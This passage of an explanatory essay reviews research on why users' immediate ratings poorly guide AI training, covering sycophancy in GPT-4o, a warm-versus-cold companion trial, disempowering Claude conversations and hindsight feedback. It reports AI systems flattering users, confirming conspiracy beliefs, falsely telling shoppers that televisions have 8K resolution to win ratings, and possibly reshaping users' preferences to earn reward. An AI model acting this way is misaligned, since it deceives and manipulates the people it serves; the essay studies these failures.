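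The trial run was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured much the same reactions that had helped cause it. People who give flattering answers a thumbs-up in training will probably do the same in a test. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of these ratings, may have combined to make the model more flattering, though each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also calls the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

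In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But neither that post nor its follow-up reports what happened to the people who used the update, which they had for only a few days. The episode shows that users can approve of a model that its developers soon regret releasing. Researchers have to follow users for longer to find out whether approval is a poor guide to how they fare.

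### A month of conversations

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user, from being formal and impersonal to joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and taking a personal interest in the user.

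They controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make the model warmer or subtracted to make it colder. They created five versions by adding the full vector, adding half of it, leaving it out, subtracting half of it or subtracting all of it. They randomly assigned each participant to one version and one subject of discussion, either personal and emotional matters or British government policy.

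The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones among people who talked to the AI for a month. The ratings are on scales from 0 to 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | What it stands for | Warmer versions minus colder versions |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | Liking | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | Liking | +4 |
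| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Wanting | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Wanting | +5.8 |
| How helpful the AI was | Usefulness | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Emotional health after a month | Well-being | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | Well-being | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People first rated the warmer versions as more engaging than the colder ones, but this gap later shrank by 62 per cent. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people coming to find the colder versions more engaging. A developer who relied on the first day's ratings would have greatly overestimated the final gap, but would still have picked the version people preferred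 at the end.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their results support this for how engaging the AI seemed, but not for how helpful it was. People did not rate the warmer versions as significantly more helpful overall, and this did not change significantly over the month. People may find a chatbot charming while already knowing that it isn't especially useful, so part of the error may come from what developers ask, as it did when Levine and colleagues asked students about an election.

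People rated the moderately warm version, made by adding half of the vector, above both the colder and the warmer ones. It also produced the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as warm as theirs would be with 0.28 of the vector added. A developer who kept adjusting a typical model to raise its immediate ratings would therefore probably make it somewhat warmer, bringing it closer to the version that people became most attached to.

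Adding more of the vector made the model warmer, but it also steadily increased the model's tendency to agree with users in tests on standard questions. The trial therefore can't show whether people were responding to the friendliness or to the agreement.

The well-being scores come from questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact, which participants answered before and after the month. For emotional health, the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so any effect of a warmer AI over this period was very small. But this compares a warm AI with a cold one, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no AI.

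The topic of conversation provides a clearer example of higher ratings accompanying worse well-being. In the first conversation, people assigned to emotional topics rated the AI 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people assigned to policy did. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 SD worse than the policy group's. The difference is tiny and may have little to do with AI. Someone who talks about their problems every weekday might feel a little worse than someone who discusses tax policy, whoever they are talking to. Those who discussed emotional topics for a month also had about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

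### How well the trial measures liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that liking and wanting had begun to diverge, as they have for Leo at the casino. Their evidence about liking is fairly good because participants rated how likeable and engaging the AI was straight after each conversation, when they had only a few minutes to remember. Those who discussed emotional topics also recorded their mood before and after each conversation. On average, the warmer versions improved mood by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but the improvement faded over the month, much as the ratings did.

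The evidence about wanting is weaker. It comes from participants' ratings of a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People can feel sad that something has ended without feeling an urge to go back to it, as when they finish a novel. Sadness also rose over the month for every version of the AI, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access to it.

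The question about seeking AI companionship in future is closer to decision utility, but people answer it by predicting their own behaviour. Leo might honestly say at home that he did not intend to gamble, so a survey could miss the kind of wanting the theory describes. It could also count someone like Maria, who plans to do something for a reason but feels no urge to do it.

The trial's one real choice came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. They reported much more sadness at parting than those who left without a goodbye (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the single statement measures some kind of attachment. But the share who said goodbye did not differ significantly on average between the warmer and colder versions, partly because people who had used the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often.

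Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's ratings changed. They found that 45.2 per cent of participants came to like the AI more and to feel sadder at parting, while 23.0 per cent felt sadder but liked it less. They describe this second pattern as a signal of dependency, but about a quarter of participants would have shown it if each person's liking and sadness had risen or fallen at random.

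Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern, an increase of about four percentage points. Between people who had emotional conversations with a warm AI and people who discussed policy with a cold one, the difference was one in 11. A warm AI therefore seems to make some people sadder to leave it even as they enjoy it less. It is unknown whether they would go on to use it against their own wishes.

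### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

People in a trial talk to an AI because researchers pay them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read and classify the conversations.

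The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion that the neighbours are spying on him, tell him that his partner is a bad person, or write a break-up message for him to send unchanged. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't tell whether the conversation had changed what the user believed or did.

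Sharma and colleagues used the December conversations to measure how common these cases are. To find out what users thought of them, they used a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of these ratings were thumbs-up. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What Claude might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs of actual distortion |
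|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

Users therefore tended to approve of these conversations unless they knew that something had already gone wrong. Some had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or helped write, then came back to say they regretted it. One typical complaint was "I should have listened to my own intuition".

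Users who had adopted a false belief mostly expressed no regret. Some became convinced of elaborate conspiracies, and appeared to end relationships or send hostile messages as a result, but still gave Claude a thumbs-up. They couldn't complain of a harm they didn't know about, so asking for ratings later would help only if they had discovered the truth by then.

The low approval after users had acted shows that some people regret following an AI's advice, but not that people who follow it usually do. The researchers identified distorted actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, so these conversations were bound to include many unhappy users. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and came back to say they were delighted with the reply would probably not have counted as a case of distortion.

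Sharma and colleagues found no signs of actual distortion of value judgements among the 1.5 million December conversations, so the low approval in the rated set may be based on very few cases.

An answer can also have the potential to distort without doing harm. To study how developers' own scoring systems treat such answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote test conversations, including one in which a parent asks what to do about a toddler who is screaming because the television is off. Both answers they compare advise the parent to keep it off. The one they classify as disempowering only tells the parent what to do, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best. A parent dealing with a tantrum could reasonably prefer the first answer and never regret it. Sharma and colleagues accept that high approval might reflect people's lasting wish to defer to others.

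The same test suggests that training needn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 conversations designed to elicit distorting answers, then picked the best ones using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This barely changed the share of distorting answers. The reward model didn't favour them, as users' thumbs-up ratings seem to, but it didn't filter them out either.

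All of these comparisons are observational. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and may be more likely to do so when it went very well or very badly. Their rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows what they would have thought of a different answer. Severe cases are also so rare that even a large gap in approval would barely change the overall share of thumbs-up ratings, so a company that tracked only that share would be unlikely to notice them.

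On the other hand, the study probably misses much of the regret. A user whose relationship suffers because of a message may not return to the same conversation to tell Claude about it. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would also miss regret that the user expressed in a new one.

### Six weeks with an app, two weeks without ChatGPT

Randomised trials can show whether an AI changes how people feel, even if they never tell the AI. Two trials published in 2026 had results that seem to conflict. In one, students felt better after getting access to an AI, and in the other, regular users of AI felt less lonely after they stopped using it.

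Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave an app called Flourish to some of 486 American undergraduates and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks users about their mood, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. The researchers asked students to use it at least twice a week, and on average they used it on about three and a half days.

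After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive moods than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap had grown since week four, so the benefit had not worn off as students got used to the app. Loneliness fell in both groups, and slightly faster among those with the app. Negative moods, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

This is evidence that an AI can improve how people feel over several weeks. However, the students on the waiting list got nothing in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in something that was supposed to help. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another advises it and owns shares in it. The last survey was at week six, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted beyond then.

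In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

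Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt they had more social support, while their working time did not differ significantly. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from an AI, such as a recipe. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

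By the standard of revealed preference, ChatGPT made these people better off, since they had chosen to use it for at least 15 minutes a day. The trial doesn't show that they were wrong. Giving up AI improved their social lives, but it did not significantly improve their emotional state or general well-being. A person might also accept a little more loneliness to get more done, as some of the medical students accepted a worse social life for prestige. But to make that trade knowingly, they would have to realise that asking a chatbot for a recipe means one less conversation with their mother, and few people are likely to think of this when they open the app.

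The people in this trial may not be typical, because they had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who valued it more. They also knew how long they had to stop, which could have influenced their answers. About 26 per cent of those who stopped for one day dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of those who stopped for two weeks, though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

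The two trials' results may differ because Flourish encourages students to contact other people, whereas ChatGPT can save users the trouble of asking anyone else. An AI's effect on loneliness may depend more on whether it leads people towards others or away from them than on how pleasant it is to talk to. A rating at the end of a chat would be a poor measure of whether people then have more or less contact with others.

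The effect also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness temporarily, including over a week. Talking to the AI helped more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting an AI every day reduced loneliness less than texting an assigned human partner, although participants had briefly met their human partners in person beforehand. An AI companion could therefore help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, but leave someone worse off if it replaced time with other people.

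All of these trials measured people's feelings over weeks. Friendships and the habit of making one's own decisions can take years to fade, so trials this short could miss the most serious harms. They could also miss benefits that build up slowly, such as a shy person becoming more confident by practising difficult conversations.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. Researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained use of an AI for companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers linked to less contact with other people. But only 439 users answered the second survey, and the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to use the service or to stop, so some users may have turned to it because they were already losing touch with their friends.

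## Whose judgement could an AI be trained on instead?

A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three models in an online shop has it. The shop's chatbot tells him that two of them have it. He gives the chatbot a high rating and orders one of the two. If the developers had asked for his rating after he discovered that the television wasn't 8K, he would have given a much lower one.

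Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a case like this in *RLHS* to argue that RLHF can train a chatbot to mislead people. People who rate advice before acting on it have to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. A chatbot that exaggerates can therefore earn better ratings than one that tells the truth. Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback instead, in which people rate an answer only after seeing its real or simulated consequences.

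Waiting for real consequences takes time and can hurt people, so the researchers simulated the consequences. An AI model plays a customer, who talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A simulator then works out whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the customer learns this before giving a rating. The simulator ignores what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by praising the product.

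### The television experiment

In the simulated shop, the chatbot could see eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues also built versions in which the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses, and collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. AI models replaced the human raters throughout.

The researchers trained with PPO, following the usual steps of RLHF, and also with DPO, which let them skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly to favour the answers that had won comparisons.

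They also scored how well each customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when a $1,000 television would have been suitable scored 0.8.

After one chatbot was trained with PPO on immediate ratings, its customers reported an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average score was −0.71, so at least 71 per cent of them must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight ratings, average satisfaction fell to 0.41 and the average score rose to 0.18. With DPO, the average score was −0.51 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for hindsight ratings.

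Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both trained with DPO. The researchers gave each person a requirement, such as 8K resolution. People rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
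|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. Training on hindsight ratings also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up answers, a model scored 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings, and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

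This is good evidence that later ratings can expose false claims. But the researchers told people what to want, and the second rating depended largely on a single fact, so participants didn't have to find out whether an 8K picture would make their evenings more enjoyable.

### What a rating in hindsight could miss

Liang and colleagues did not test hindsight feedback on anything people had lived through, so any account of how it would work for a holiday is an inference from the research on memory and prediction.

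If Ruth rates an itinerary after coming home, she rates it from memory. If her memory follows the peak-end rule, she will prefer the safari drive to the beach, although the beach scores higher on a plain sum of her enjoyment. An AI trained on such ratings would recommend the drive. It might also learn to save the best outing for the last day, which would improve her rating of a dull fortnight without making the other days any better.

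Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings come closer to the ideal as raters see further into the future. Suppose that each period adds between 0 and 1 to a person's utility, and counts for 0.9 times as much as the period before. If raters see ten periods ahead, later periods could still change the comparison between two chatbots by up to 3.1 units. If they see 50 periods ahead, later periods could change it by less than 0.05. However, the proof assumes that raters compare total utility, with only random error. People who neglect duration don't do this, and the longer the future they see, the more duration they can neglect.

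Simulated hindsight has different weaknesses, because nobody has lived through the outcome. Someone who reads that Ruth was bored for three hours has to imagine the boredom, much as healthy people imagine life on dialysis. The rating is closer to a well-informed prediction than to a memory. This can be an advantage, since a written account can state how long each part lasted, as the descriptions of the two cold-water trials did. A simulation can also reveal a falsehood the user would never have discovered, such as a conspiracy theory that a chatbot had confirmed.

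The simulator can also make mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes give the chatbot no reason to lie, because they don't depend on what it tells the customer. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, the average score after PPO training fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

But an honest chatbot can still give bad advice if the simulator is always wrong in the same direction. Suppose it predicts that by Wednesday Ruth's enjoyment would be 6 on a new outing and 4 on a return to the waterhole, when the true figures are 3 and 5. Training would then favour a week of new outings, and the raters would approve because they see only the simulated week. An AI model that learned about holidays from what people write could easily make this mistake, because people write down their predictions and memories far more often than they keep an hourly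 record.

### Recommending nothing

An AI could leave the choice to the user when it can't predict an outcome well. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates an app that does this when suggesting places to go after work.

They define the net utility of an outing as the enjoyment it brings minus the time and money spent getting there. The regret of a recommendation is a calculated loss, not a feeling: the net utility of the best available outing minus that of the recommended one. Suppose a restaurant across town would give a traveller 8 units of enjoyment but take 5 units of time and money to reach, while a nearby café would give 6 and take 1. Their net utilities are 3 and 5, so recommending the restaurant has a regret of 2. The app estimates the regret of recommending each place and withholds any recommendation whose regret exceeds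 a ceiling.

Uğurel and Yabe tested the rule on 250 simulated travellers in an imaginary city. The apps learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers compared the results on day 60.

| | Average net utility | Trips with negative net utility | How often the app recommended nothing | Travellers worse off than without an app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 0.05 | 42% | Always | – |
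| Standard app | 0.09 | 37% | 33% | 40% |
| App with a regret limit | 0.24 | 23% | 45% | 31% |
| App that knows each traveller's preferences | 0.38 | 18% | 41% | 28% |

The app with a regret limit recommended nothing in 45 per cent of cases, a modest increase on the standard app, which recommended nothing in a third. The limit closed about half of the utility gap between the standard app and the one that knew everyone's preferences, less than the two-thirds that Uğurel and Yabe report. Almost a third of travellers would still have done better without it.

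The best ceiling was fairly lenient. Stricter ones lowered average utility because they removed too many good suggestions, and travellers went back to their own choices, which were worse on average.

The researchers could calculate regret because they had written the formula for each traveller's utility. The travellers' feedback also came from what they had experienced, without the memory errors that real people make. The simulation shows that withholding doubtful recommendations can help if an app can estimate enjoyment reasonably well. It doesn't show that a real app could make those estimates. When an app recommends nothing, people do whatever they would have done otherwise, which is a sensible fallback for Ruth, who can choose between two good holidays, but a poor one for Leo outside the casino.

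### Standards for a good assistant

Hindsight ratings and regret limits are both ways to find out more accurately what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong basic aim for a general-purpose assistant.

They point out that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, and that people often work out what they prefer only when they have to choose. For some values, there may be no exact amount of one that makes up for losing some of another, so a single score can hide the fact that a person has no settled preference. Bernheim similarly doubts that feelings add up to one overall level of happiness.

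Preferences also change. If Ruth changes her mind because she has learned more about safaris, an AI can aim at what she would want with full information. But people sometimes change what they value without becoming better informed. They may take up an art and come to love it, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in such cases neither the earlier nor the later preferences are more rational, so an AI needs some other reason for choosing which to serve.

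They propose training an AI to meet the standards of its role. A general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance. It wouldn't assume it knew what the user wanted. If someone faced a hard choice, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which was better. It would let their values develop without manipulating them, and would refuse to harm others on their behalf. If Ruth couldn't decide between the safari and the beach, it would explain what each was like and leave the decision to her.

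Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, rather than saying what they want for themselves. Under their proposal, developers would also have to state the standards openly, and the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on them.

This approach deals with the television case more directly than hindsight does. A shop assistant who lies about a product breaks a standard of the job even if the customer is happy, so nobody has to simulate the customer's disappointment. The approach helps less with Ruth's itinerary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference learning for narrow tasks, including travel planning, because people generally know how to weigh time against comfort. But Ruth could weigh these well and still overestimate how much she will enjoy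 a seventh different outing.

The best case for keeping preferences starts with who would write the standards that replaced them. A company that overrules its users' preferences has to rely on someone's view of what is good for them, most obviously its own. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* makes a similar argument about instructions. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

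Preferences also contain information that no general standard could supply. Maria knew what it would mean to her brother if she came to the casino, and a standard of protecting her evening would have left this out. People who can reject advice have some protection when the assistant, or whoever wrote its standards, is wrong about them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept most of this, because their assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to help. The remaining disagreement is about whether satisfying those preferences is the definition of success or only evidence of it. The two views would usually lead to the same behaviour in an assistant that people use for one task at a time, but they lead to different behaviour when someone relies on an AI for years and their preferences change.

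### What developers write

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The company still treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the basic aim as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

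In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Spec rejects two simpler policies: a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", as the television chatbot did, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which the Spec calls a risk of paternalism. Its example is a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

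In the welfare debate, this is closest to Bernheim's policy of deferring to choices people make when they understand their options. The Spec adds another value, human agency, which Newsroom America summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Agency resembles the capabilities of Sen and Nussbaum in that a person can lose either without feeling any worse.

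Anthropic's constitution for Claude appeals to what users would endorse on reflection. If Claude asks the user to reflect and then acts on the answer, this is close to Ferreira's idea of a confirmed choice. If Claude has to predict the answer, it is closer to preference purification and shares the problem that careful reflection may not lead to a single answer. These comparisons are interpretations, since the constitution and the Spec are guides to behaviour, not theories of welfare. Mowshowitz contrasts them differently, describing the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

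Suppose Leo tells a chatbot in the morning that he wants to stop gambling, and that night asks it for directions to the casino. Under the new Spec, models should use earlier conversations as evidence of what people intend. A model that followed it would probably remind Leo of what he said, and give him the directions if he still wanted them. A model that went by what Leo would endorse on reflection might do the same or refuse, depending on whether it predicted his reflections at home or outside the casino. The Spec avoids this problem by leaving the decision to Leo, but he makes it when he is most tempted.

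Nobody can tell from the documents alone how models will handle such cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples give models little guidance on difficult cases, because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once.

### When the AI changes the judge

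Each of these proposals relies on people's choices, ratings, reflections or agreed standards. An AI that talks to someone every day can influence all four. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system could become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Satisfying those wants would then be poor evidence that the system had made anyone better off.

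Suppose that before using an AI companion, a woman rates an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with the AI at 5. After a year of spending most evenings with the AI, she rates an evening with friends at 4 and one with the AI at 6. Replacing friends with the AI makes an evening 3 points worse by her earlier ratings but 2 points better by her later ones. A developer who asked her only at the end of the year would conclude that the AI had done well.

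Trusting her earlier ratings instead would be too simple, because the figures could be exactly the same if the AI had taught her the piano and she had come to prefer practising to going out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that avoiding manipulation requires a way to separate legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones, and that it isn't obvious how to do this. One possible test, the standard of consumer autonomy, is whether she knows about the influence and accepts it. But a year of conversations could also have changed what she is willing to accept.

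Hindsight feedback does not solve this problem. In Liang and colleagues' mathematical model, each user has fixed preferences, so a conversation can change what the customer believes about the television but not how much he cares about 8K. A real chatbot could persuade him that resolution hardly matters, and he would then be satisfied with an ordinary television even after learning the truth about it. The chatbot's advice would sometimes be good, but his rating couldn't show whether it was.

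If training leads an AI to seek the highest total reward across all its conversations, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it could gain by persuading users to make requests that are easier to satisfy. They suggest designing an AI that ranks outcomes only within a given series of requests. If Ruth asked for an itinerary, it would prefer a good itinerary to a bad one, and if she asked for a poem, it would prefer a good poem to a bad one. But it would have no preference about which she asked for, so it would gain nothing by steering her. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this into large systems. The design also wouldn't prevent an AI from changing people's tastes by accident, as the companion may have done.

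Any one conversation has less influence on the standards for a good assistant, because many people have to agree on them. But more and more of those people will have used AI assistants. Someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot for years might sincerely think that a good assistant never criticises.

Developers could reduce the problem by asking people what they want from an AI before they start using it, and asking again after a few weeks without it. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks shows that such breaks are practical, at least for people who are paid to take them. Researchers could also randomly assign some people to use an AI companion for a year and others to go without, then ask both groups how much they value their friends. If the answers differed, the researchers would know that the AI had changed people's judgement, but they would still have to decide which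 group's judgement to use.
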